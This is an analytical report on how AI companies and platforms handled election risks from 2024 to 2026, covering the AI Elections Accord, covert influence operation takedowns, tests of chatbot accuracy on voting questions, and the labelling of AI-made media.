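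Campaign chatbots that talk to voters are a clearer breach of OpenAI's rule when they run on OpenAI's models. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) reported that campaigns were increasingly using such chatbots in 2026 and warned that they could make promises the candidate doesn't support. But a campaign can build one on another company's model or an open model, so the trend alone does not show that OpenAI failed to enforce its rule.

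Shortly before the midterms, OpenAI set up a "war room" to watch for misuse of its products and unwanted behaviour by its models (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*). OpenAI also kept political ads out of ChatGPT, though it promised this only for "this cycle".

### Reports on covert influence operations

OpenAI has published much more about covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. In its first report devoted to them, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), OpenAI said it had closed the accounts involved and believed its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences.

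OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the company closed accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write about the US presidential campaign and other subjects. Microsoft had investigated the same network, which it called Storm-2035. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, Microsoft found four websites that posed as news outlets and targeted American voters on opposite sides of politics. Because two companies identified the same operation, OpenAI's account is more credible than an ordinary self-report.

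OpenAI continued to publish these reports after the accord expired. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, reports that the company had banned Russian accounts promoting a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

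OpenAI reported two more cases on 8 October, less than a month before the midterms, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operation used a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranian operation concerned the United States more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

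Those articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, OpenAI took more than a year to stop them. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher whom Ahmed quotes, said the text seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

Closing accounts does not always end an operation. In October 2025, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation it had reported a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the people behind it had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools.

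### Why outsiders cannot see how much misuse a company catches

These reports show that OpenAI looks for covert operations and finds some, but like its count of refused image requests, they can't show how much misuse it misses. Missed influence operations are harder to estimate than missed image requests because the operators try to look like ordinary users. The Russian and Iranian operators hid their locations with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. An agent's request for help with propaganda also looks much like an employee's request for help with an article.

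Outsiders know even less, since they can't read other people's conversations with ChatGPT. A campaign email or news article written with AI usually has no mark that readers can check, and a person may have edited it before publication. Operators also use different AI models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so even OpenAI may see only a small part of an operation.

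The same problem affects OpenAI's claims about impact. In November 2024, the company reported no evidence that operations aimed at the US election had gone viral or built lasting audiences through its models. That is reassuring about the operations it found, but the most successful one might have gone unrecognised.

An auditor could roughly estimate the share of violations OpenAI catches by opening 100 test accounts, using each to break the campaign rules in a known way, and counting how many were caught. Real operatives are probably better at hiding than auditors, so the true share is probably lower. OpenAI would have to agree not to punish the testers. Mozilla evidently worried about this, because it added a note to its 2024 experiment saying that punishing researchers "is not a good look".

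### Chatbot answers to voters in 2024

Anyone can check a chatbot's answers to voters, since the correct answers are public. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a research lab in Princeton, ran an early test at Columbia University on 25 January 2024. This was ten days after OpenAI published its election rules and three weeks before the accord.

Election officials and AI experts put the same questions to five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral. They judged more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful (Burke, 2024, *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’*). Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds wrong. Four of the five models answered incorrectly that voters in Nevada could not register in the final weeks before an election, although the state has allowed registration on election day since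 2019. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California.

Meta's spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used an API, the connection developers use to build their own products, instead of an ordinary chatbot. The objection is partly fair, because a company may add a referral to an official voting site only in its own app, and an API test would miss it. But voters also use products that other firms build through APIs, and the spokesman was not sure whether Meta's guide for developers mentioned elections.

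The test is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of broken promises. Anthropic, for example, had not yet introduced its voting-information feature and told Burke it would do so in the coming weeks.

OpenAI later reported that ChatGPT referred people to CanIVote.org in about one million responses in the month before the US election. On election day and the day after, in about two million responses, it told people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press. These figures show that OpenAI introduced the referrals it had promised and that many people saw them. OpenAI did not say how many voting questions people had asked, so the figures can't show how often ChatGPT failed to refer them.

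In one of the year's best-known errors, Grok wrongly told X users after Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024 that ballot deadlines had passed in several states, and that Kamala Harris therefore could not replace him on the Democratic ticket. Clapman (2024) described the false claim about Harris in *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information*. X did not breach the accord, because Grok's answers were text, which the accord did not cover.

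### Tests of voting information in 2026

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, ran a larger test in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) covered six models and ten states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They put every question to each model once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

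In English, 71% of those answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but left out something important, such as a deadline. About 12% were outdated or wrong and could have misled a voter. For example, two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November instead of 3 November.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
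|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Under 64% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Each English score is based on 150 answers, so chance could move a score near 64% by about eight points either way. The order of the bottom four models therefore means little, but the gap between them and GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance. The drop in Spanish is more worrying, because voters who don't read English well may find it harder to check an answer against official sources.

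De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the models would probably do better in an average state. They tested every model except Meta's through an API, so the results do not show whether Anthropic still refers Claude's users to a voting site, or how well OpenAI's newer safeguards work. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT in the United States information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials.

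The States United Democracy Center, which supports election officials, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries as voters see them. In the autumn of 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no errors in 402 responses in early 2026.

That result is less impressive than it looks. The second round covered three states instead of six. Around 2 February, partway through the study, Google also began answering many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contained no claims that could be wrong.

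States United criticised Google for removing the explanations, and its researchers asked Google's AI why the change was made. The answer mentioned accuracy and making money from AI search, but a chatbot's explanation of its maker's decisions is weak evidence of the reasons for them. The change fits Google's 2023 promise to limit AI answers about elections. Voters who get ten links have more work to do, but they are less likely to act on a deadline that an AI made up.

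ChatGPT's answers were accurate but often incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of its lists left out at least one declared candidate. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of answers about polling places, but in only 33.6% of answers to other questions. The website figures don't directly test OpenAI's 2024 promise, which was about CanIVote.org rather than state sites, but they suggest that ChatGPT still wasn't consistently referring voters to official sources by early 2026.

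The ISD and States United results are compatible, even though ISD found many faulty answers and States United found no errors. ISD asked about recent changes in the law and counted a missing deadline against an answer. States United asked more basic questions and counted omissions separately.

All six models in the ISD study did well on the leading questions. None endorsed a false claim in more than 4% of its English answers, which agrees with the Brennan Center's finding that chatbots reject election conspiracy theories. Chatbots may do worse with new claims that nobody has debunked yet. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend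 Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

Chatbots are also little help to a voter who wants to know whether a video is real. Ahmed reports that most chatbots in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests could not recognise AI-made pictures, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves.

The companies could publish their own accuracy tests before each election. In May 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked seven AI companies whether they had audited their models' answers about federal candidates and would release the findings before November, according to MeriTalk. Published company tests would usefully supplement outside studies, which can test only a few states at a time and may be out of date once a company updates its model.

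### AI-made ads in the 2026 campaigns

Political advertisers had spent at least $137 million promoting AI-made ads by mid-October 2026 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Poynter, a journalism institute, later put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, Nieman Lab reported in November. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose this (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

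The totals measure what advertisers paid to show the ads, and most of that money would have gone to broadcasters and online platforms. They also include ads in which AI only replaced stock footage. They do not identify the tools used, and a campaign that OpenAI turned away could have used a company with looser rules or an open model. The totals therefore do not show that campaigns broke the AI companies' rules on a scale of $187 million.

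They do show that company bans did not keep AI out of political advertising. OpenAI's current rule covers images and video for or against a candidate as well as text, so an ad-maker who used its tools for a large campaign would probably have broken it. The small 2024 total is not good evidence that that year's stricter rules worked, because video generators were also much worse then.

The 70% figure doesn't show how many ads broke a rule. An ad that doesn't disclose its use of AI may break a platform's rule or a state law, but neither applies everywhere, and Google's and Meta's rules for their own services don't cover television ads. The true share of AI ads without a disclosure may be even higher, because researchers can easily count an ad that carries one but may not notice AI in an ad that doesn't.

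## Checking whether platforms detected and labelled fakes

In the accord, the signatories that run social networks and video services committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive AI election content and to dealing appropriately with what they found. By the end of 2024, Meta, YouTube, LinkedIn and TikTok had all introduced AI labels or promised to. But when journalists uploaded AI-made pictures and videos in 2025 and 2026, the platforms often failed to label them, even when the files carried a mark that software could read.

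### How a post gets a label

A platform has several ways to find out that AI made a post, and then has to decide what to do about it. Any of these steps can fail:

1. Software looks in the uploaded file for a provenance signal, such as signed metadata (C2PA) or an invisible watermark. It finds nothing if the generator never added a mark, if a screenshot removed the metadata, or if the platform doesn't have the right watermark detector.
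2. A classifier examines the picture or sound itself, but it misses some fakes and flags some genuine posts.
3. The uploader ticks a box to disclose the use of AI. Some honest users forget, and anyone trying to deceive voters has a good reason not to tick it.
4. Users or fact-checkers report the post. They may know things that software doesn't, such as where a candidate really was that day, but they see the post only after it has started to spread.
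5. The platform labels the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people), removes it or leaves it alone. Even a correct label does little good if it appears late or where few people look.

The final decision is hard because a picture made by AI may not deceive anyone. The accord covered only deceptive content, but platforms usually label any realistic AI content so that they don't have to judge political claims. The drawback is that an invented scene of ballot stuffing gets the same label as a harmless AI sunset.

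A platform can also detect AI content without telling its users. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. YouTube and TikTok had ways to detect AI video but did not always flag it to viewers right away, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Delay matters near an election. The Slovak fake of 2023 had been on Facebook for almost seven hours when fact-checkers published their finding, two days before the vote.

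### Why false alarms matter when fakes are rare

Deceptive fakes are a tiny share of what people post on a large platform, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag the wrong posts. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts are fakes, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
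| Other posts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All posts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are correct, or about one in 12. The error rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to 999,000 posts. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of posts that are fakes, s is the share of fakes that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags. If half of the posts were fakes, as they might be in a laboratory test, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A company can therefore quote an impressive test result for a classifier whose alarms would mostly be wrong on its platform.

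A platform could reduce the problem in several ways, but each has a drawback. Moderators could check every alarm, which at two minutes each would take about 363 hours per million posts. The platform could set a stricter threshold. If that cut the false alarms to 0.05% of other posts but caught only 60% of the fakes, it would produce 600 true alarms and about 500 false ones, and miss 400 fakes. The platform could also run the classifier only where fakes are more common, perhaps on fast-spreading videos of candidates, but it would miss fakes elsewhere.

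When a platform mistakes a genuine video of a candidate for a fake, removing it censors true information during a campaign. Labelling it as fake is less harmful, but gives a politician an excuse to dismiss real evidence.

Platforms have a good reason to be careful with classifiers. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes tools that look for patterns of manipulation as unreliable and says that platforms have not widely deployed them. That reason does not apply to signed metadata. A valid C2PA record that names an AI generator is much stronger evidence than a classifier's result, so a platform that ignores such records misses the cases that are easiest to identify.

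### What the platforms reported for 2024

Google, LinkedIn and Meta described their labels in the AI Elections Accord updates of September 2024. The table adds what the other large platforms among the signatories said that year:

| Platform | Detection and labelling | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | From May, labels on pictures from other companies' generators that carried industry-standard signals; users had to disclose realistic AI video and audio | AI content under 1% of fact-checked misinformation |
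| YouTube (Google) | Creators had to disclose realistic AI content; label in the description, and on the video player for election content | None in its update |
| LinkedIn | A "Cr" icon on pictures and videos with C2PA metadata, which users could click to see their origin | None in its update |
| TikTok | A promise to label AI video using C2PA metadata | Found over 97% of the videos it removed under its broader integrity rules before anyone reported them |
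| X | "Exploring" ways to detect AI content; users' Community Notes on misleading posts | About 3,500 notes on media, showing on more than 331,000 posts |
| Snapchat (Snap) | Not established | Not established |

None of these figures gives the share of AI fakes that a platform caught. To estimate that share, a company would need to know how many fakes it missed, for example by having people closely examine a random sample of posts. An easier method is to upload known AI content and count how many posts are labelled, as journalists later did.

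Meta also acted against fakes without having to detect AI. Clegg (2024) wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that the company had taken down around 20 covert influence operations that year by studying how accounts behaved instead of what they posted. He also described fake videos about the US election that American intelligence agencies had linked to Russia. The videos first appeared on X and Telegram. When a few people in the US reposted them on Meta's services, Meta labelled them as reportedly linked to Russian influence operations. A voter probably learns more from such a label than from "AI info", but a platform can add one only after someone else has identified the source.

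### What Meta's "less than 1%" measures

Clegg's statement, published in December 2024, also contains the year's best-known figure on AI and election misinformation. He wrote that during the major elections of 2024, ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics were "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation". The ratings came from Meta's outside fact-checking partners, as Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) makes clear. As a fraction, the figure is:

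ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics ÷ all fact-checked misinformation

The percentage's numerator and denominator seem to cover different subjects. The numerator is limited to politics and social topics, while the denominator, as worded, would include a false cancer cure or a celebrity hoax. If only a fifth of all fact-checked misinformation was political, AI could have made up as much as 5% of that fifth. Clegg did not give the numbers behind the percentage, so readers can't work out the true share.

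The figure also covers only posts that fact-checkers rated, so it doesn't measure how often voters saw fakes. A fake that reached millions of people may count no more than one that reached a few hundred. Fact-checkers choose which posts to examine, and they can rate a post as AI content only if they recognise it. The percentage would therefore have been low even if Meta and its partners had missed every convincing fake.

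The figure is still useful evidence. If AI fakes had flooded Facebook in 2024, fact-checkers would almost certainly have noticed a good number of them, and the share would have been well above 1%. But the figure is much weaker support for Clegg's other claim, that Meta's existing policies and processes "proved sufficient" to reduce the risk, because a small number of known fakes does not show how well Meta handled them or how many it missed.

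Clegg also acknowledged that Meta's error rates were too high when it enforced its rules, and that it too often took down or restricted harmless posts.

### What happened when journalists uploaded AI media

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora and checked that the file had a C2PA record naming OpenAI as the issuer. Its reporters then posted the video on eight social platforms, using the default settings and not disclosing that it was AI-generated. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, with a label in the description, which viewers have to open. The label read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the C2PA record, so viewers could not use it to check the video's origin.

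Not every platform had promised to label such a video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use C2PA metadata to label AI video, so the test showed that both fell short. Meta had promised to use the standard only for pictures, and the Post found no sign that Snapchat was involved with the standard.

LinkedIn's result is the most awkward because the company had reported the work as done. In September 2024, it said on the accord's website that its icon appeared on videos with C2PA metadata. Thirteen months later, LinkedIn showed no icon on the Post's video, which had the metadata. This is a reason to check self-reports more than once, though one video can't show how often the icon was missing, and the fault may have been recent.

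Indicator ran a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest, which had not signed the accord, was the best at labelling pictures but labelled only 55% of them. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings, and said that labelling was a work in progress.

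Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new pictures and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved:

| Test | Material | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 pictures and videos, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 pictures (14%) |

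According to Indicator, whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made the file, the device that uploaded it and the platform. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary by the news industry standards body IPTC, adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn had thus fixed the problem that the Post found, at least for OpenAI's files. Instagram recognised some Meta AI pictures that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, probably because Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata that the other platforms could read. If so, those platforms were not solely to blame for missing them.

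That defence is weak in Instagram's case, because Meta runs both the generator and the platform and had said in 2024 that it was already labelling pictures from other companies' tools. With 105 pictures, Instagram's 14% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which still leaves it far behind LinkedIn.

Platforms would probably do worse against a determined deceiver than they did in these tests. Indicator used mainstream generators, most of which add marks, whereas someone planning an election fake could use an open model that adds none. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. He may be underestimating the work for companies that handle many file formats and devices, but LinkedIn's progress within five months suggests he is broadly right.

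AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, instead looked for AI pictures already in search results. About half of the content with AI imagery on TikTok had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, although that was only about three of 13 posts. These figures include labels that creators added themselves, which may explain why TikTok did better than in Indicator's tests. The researchers identified AI content by eye, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Labels on TikTok could be hard to see because users often put their disclosures in a long list of hashtags.

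TikTok's detection systems have labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. That count excludes the AI videos that TikTok failed to label, so TikTok could still do poorly in an upload test.

These upload tests all took place after the accord had expired, so they can't prove that a company broke it, and its loose wording would have protected the companies anyway. But the tests did find large gaps in the labelling systems that LinkedIn and Meta had described as already running.

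### Detection services outside the platforms

Voters who saw no label could look for an independent detector, but these were scarce in 2024. TrueMedia, which ran one of the best known, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would shut down its deepfake detector and release the technology for anyone to use. It closed a week later, according to the Brennan Center.

Releasing the technology was better than letting it disappear, because a newsroom or university with engineers can run it. But most voters can't, and a detector goes out of date unless somebody retrains it on the output of new generators.

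In August 2024, the security software company McAfee launched a detector that warned people when a video in their browser contained AI-made audio. It worked only on certain new PCs. McAfee started with audio because its researchers had found that most deepfake videos misled people mainly through sound.

In India, Meta helped set up a WhatsApp tip line where users could send suspicious audio or video for human analysts at a new Deepfakes Analysis Unit to assess. Analysts can look into where a recording came from as well as how it sounds, so they avoid some of a classifier's mistakes. But they are slow and expensive, and they see only what people send them.

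### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people now have a chatbot on their phone and may ask it whether a picture or recording is real. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, researchers made fake election pictures, video and audio, then gave them back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at this. They often called AI pictures real, and some invented a backstory for a picture, linking it to an event or crediting it to a photographer.

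The researchers tried again after 2 August 2026, when California's AI Transparency Act began to require large AI companies to mark their output. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reported on 5 October that most chatbots were not checking for the marks. Norden had already named Gemini as the exception. Gemini had begun to read image metadata, which made it better at recognising AI pictures. It also told users what it had found and advised them to check other sources, instead of giving a confident verdict.

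A NewsGuard test in early 2026 is consistent with the Brennan Center's result. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of Sora videos as fake once their visible watermark was removed, although OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora. With the watermark in place, ChatGPT failed on 7.5% of the videos, Grok on 30% and Gemini on none. Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", a news organisation that does not exist. The chatbots evidently relied on the visible watermark, which someone trying to deceive people would remove first.

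The Decoder's reporter also gave ChatGPT a Sora video with its C2PA record intact, and ChatGPT replied that it could find no such record. This is worse than saying that it can't check, because the user is likely to take the answer as evidence that the video is genuine.

Gemini did better with Google's own pictures, recognising those made by Nano Banana Pro in all five tests, even after NewsGuard had removed their visible watermark. It did not do well on Sora videos without a watermark. This is consistent with Gemini checking for Google's invisible SynthID mark, which Sora videos did not carry. Five tests are too few to measure its accuracy, but the contrast suggests that a chatbot does much better when it can check for a mark than when it has only the visible content to go on.

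Chatbots also make mistakes about genuine footage. Full Fact found that Grok mistook a clip of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Israel, while ChatGPT said it showed a burning apartment building in Tel Aviv. A perfect AI detector would not have prevented these errors, because the video was real and only the description was false.

Companies could fix part of this fairly easily by having chatbots pass uploaded files to software that reads C2PA records and watermarks, then report the result in plain words. Google has done this for C2PA in the Gemini app, according to Indicator. OpenAI also released a checking tool in 2026, but it is on a separate web page that voters have to know about. Until other chatbots do what Gemini does, their safest answer to "Is this picture real?" is that they don't know.

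### Moderation after the accord expired

On 7 January 2025, a week after the accord expired, Meta announced it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and use Community Notes written by users, as X does. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased.

The change removed a safeguard that Meta had listed in its accord update four months earlier. When fact-checkers rated a post false or altered, including by AI, Meta used to show it lower in people's feeds and add an explanation. Meta also lost the source of its "less than 1%" figure for American elections, so nobody can compare 2024 with the 2026 midterms on that measure.

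Far more people can write user notes than any fact-checking organisation could employ, and readers who distrust journalists may take the notes more seriously. But the notes seem to cover few false posts. In September 2026, Indicator reported that crowdsourced fact-checks on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The posts that one website chose to debunk may not be typical, and the figure doesn't show how many of them the old programme would have reached.

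In 2024, Meta relied on political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. From 1 June 2026, its systems scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and labelled pictures or video made with generative AI, and advertisers could not opt out (Compare the Cloud). As written, the new policy was stronger, and it took effect before that year's midterms.

Other platforms acted mainly against the large number of low-quality AI posts. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, LinkedIn added a button for reporting these posts on 30 July 2026 and used classifiers to recommend them less, and from 2 August Snapchat stopped recommending videos made entirely by AI in Spotlight, its public video feed. Demotion may slow the spread of an election fake, but it doesn't warn the people who still see it.

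*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 11 November 2026 that X was testing an automatic way to detect and tag AI posts. This was eight days after the midterms and 33 months after X signed the accord.

Meta announced its strictest labelling rule on 2 December, a month after the midterms. Instagram and Facebook now limit the reach of realistic AI pictures, video and audio that users fail to label (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Accounts that keep breaking the rule are no longer recommended to new people. The rule exempts obviously unreal content and pictures with only minor edits. Meta notifies creators when it limits a post, and they can add the label or ask for a review.

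The rule gives ordinary creators a reason to disclose, which the old tick box did not. It will work against people who want to deceive only as well as Meta's detection does, and in March Instagram had labelled only one in seven of Indicator's pictures. If Meta relies more on classifiers to catch more fakes, false alarms will become more common. Instagram acknowledged that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that wider enforcement could produce more errors. A review can restore a genuine campaign video's reach, but it would have to be quick in the last days before a vote.

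## Whether the accord changed what companies did

A company could keep its commitments by doing what it had already planned, so the accord deserves credit for a safeguard only if the company would otherwise have skipped, delayed or weakened it. There is little evidence that this happened. Google, Meta and OpenAI announced their best-known measures before the accord, several companies that never signed took similar steps, and some signatories loosened their rules after it expired. The accord probably did more to make companies report on their safeguards than to change them.

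### What came before the accord and what came after

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Adobe, Arm, Microsoft and Truepic, all later signatories, helped to found C2PA |
| August 2023 | Google launched SynthID for images |
| September–November 2023 | Google, then Meta, said that political advertisers would have to disclose AI content |
| 15 January 2024 | OpenAI published its election policy, including the campaigning ban and its plans for C2PA metadata |
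| 6 February 2024 | Meta announced a plan to label AI pictures that carry industry-standard signals |
| 8 February 2024 | Google joined C2PA's steering committee |
| 16 February 2024 | The companies launched the accord, and Anthropic published its election measures |
| May 2024 | OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee, Meta began its labels, and TikTok promised to label AI video using C2PA metadata |
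| September 2024 | Meta joined C2PA's steering committee |
| October 2024 | Stability AI blocked far more requests for about four weeks |
| May 2026 | OpenAI added SynthID to its pictures |

Google launched SynthID nearly six months before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused it. The accord might have influenced the announcements of early 2024, because some of the companies may already have been drafting it and wanted something to show when it was launched. But they already had other reasons to act. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop ways to mark AI content. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on an AI law that would require such marks.

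Some of what followed the accord also grew out of earlier plans. OpenAI had chosen C2PA metadata before it joined the steering committee, and Meta's labels came from its plan of 6 February. The accord is more likely to have influenced TikTok and LinkedIn, since both began using C2PA metadata within a few months of signing. But more generators were adding the metadata that year, which made reading it more useful to any platform.

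Nearly halfway through 2024, after signing the accord, Anthropic also added specific limits on influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation to its existing rules, according to Frazier (2025) in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*. He attributes the timing to learning during the first major election cycle in which most people could use AI tools. Anthropic also began monitoring election use with Clio, an internal tool that sorts conversations with Claude into topics, and found that fewer than 1% of conversations touched on elections. The accord required none of this, because Claude produced only text.

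The accord's effect on what companies reported is easier to see. Fourteen signatories described their work on a website that existed only because of the accord, and Senator Warner used the list of signatories to decide whom to question in 2024. Without the accord, the companies might still have published some of the same information, but probably not in response to a shared set of promises.

### Signatories and companies that did not sign

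Comparing the signatories with other companies helps to separate the accord's influence from whatever was affecting the whole industry. Ideally, researchers would have tested both groups before and after February 2024:

effect of signing = change among signatories − change among companies that did not sign

Nobody isolated the accord's effect on what companies did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's image test comes closest. It found a failure rate of 33% for the three signatories' products and 65% for Midjourney, which had not signed. But the Center published those results only a few weeks after the accord's launch, when the companies had hardly had time to change anything. Most of the 32-point gap probably existed before they signed, and the accord may have had no effect on these results.

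Midjourney also changed its rules without signing the accord. Later in March 2024, it said it would block images of Biden and Trump. Bad publicity and the approaching election could evidently lead a company to change its rules without an accord, and they affected the signatories too.

Some companies that hadn't signed the accord also marked or labelled AI content. Midjourney, Runway and Ideogram marked their pictures, and Pinterest was among the best platforms in Indicator's labelling tests. StarryAI, which hadn't signed either, blocked nothing in the weekly audit of 2024, but it was a much smaller company than OpenAI, so its results may have had more to do with resources than with not signing.

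X signed the accord, but xAI, which made X's chatbot, Grok, did not. Elon Musk controlled both companies. On 5 August 2024, five US states asked Musk in an open letter to fix Grok after it gave voters false information about the election, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). Eight days later, X's users got access to Grok's image generator, which NewsGuard found illustrated false claims far more often than OpenAI's did.

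X could argue that it had signed as a social network and that xAI was responsible for the model. That is a fair reading, since no one decides which products the accord covers, but it let the owner of both companies sign for the platform and leave out the generator built into it. The companies remained separate until xAI bought X in March 2025, after the accord had expired.

State officials' request brought a quicker result than the accord did. The officials had identified one error in one product, Grok, and asked for a specific fix. Later in August 2024, Grok began directing people who asked about elections to Vote.gov, a government website. The accord was worded too broadly for anyone to make a comparable request under it.

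### What lasted after the accord expired

There is no sign that the signatories renewed the accord after 2024. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (June 2026), 24 civil society groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections. The groups called the commitments an important starting place, mainly because they involved cooperation between companies, but complained that several platforms had since cut back their election programmes.

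In March, Sen. Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies asking them to adopt specific measures before the midterms, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). Nine of them had signed the accord, counting TikTok's US business as the same company as TikTok, which signed. The eight that had not signed included xAI, Midjourney, Pinterest and Reddit.

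His requests were much firmer than the accord:

- **Marks:** AI companies should add metadata and "prominent visible watermarks" to their output, and require firms that resell their tools to do the same.
- **Detection:** Platforms should check uploads for such marks and use classifiers on files without them.
- **Victims:** Both should look for impersonation campaigns and promptly contact the people impersonated.
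- **Records:** Platforms should keep a public database of AI or manipulated media that broke their rules.

Warner called the accord and C2PA imperfect, but counted them among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before the midterms. His assessment partly reflects how little else existed. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* reported that at least 15 campaign ads with AI content had aired since November. One, a radio ad from a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, used a synthetic version of Governor Maura Healey's voice to say things she had never said.

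Other lawmakers followed with narrower questions. In May, Representatives Lawler and Gottheimer wrote to AI companies about their chatbots' answers. In August, House members led by the Democrat Kevin Mullin wrote to Meta about its decision to end professional fact-checking in the United States. Their letter (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026) mentions a fake news bulletin about Catherine Connolly that circulated days before she won Ireland's presidential election in October 2025.

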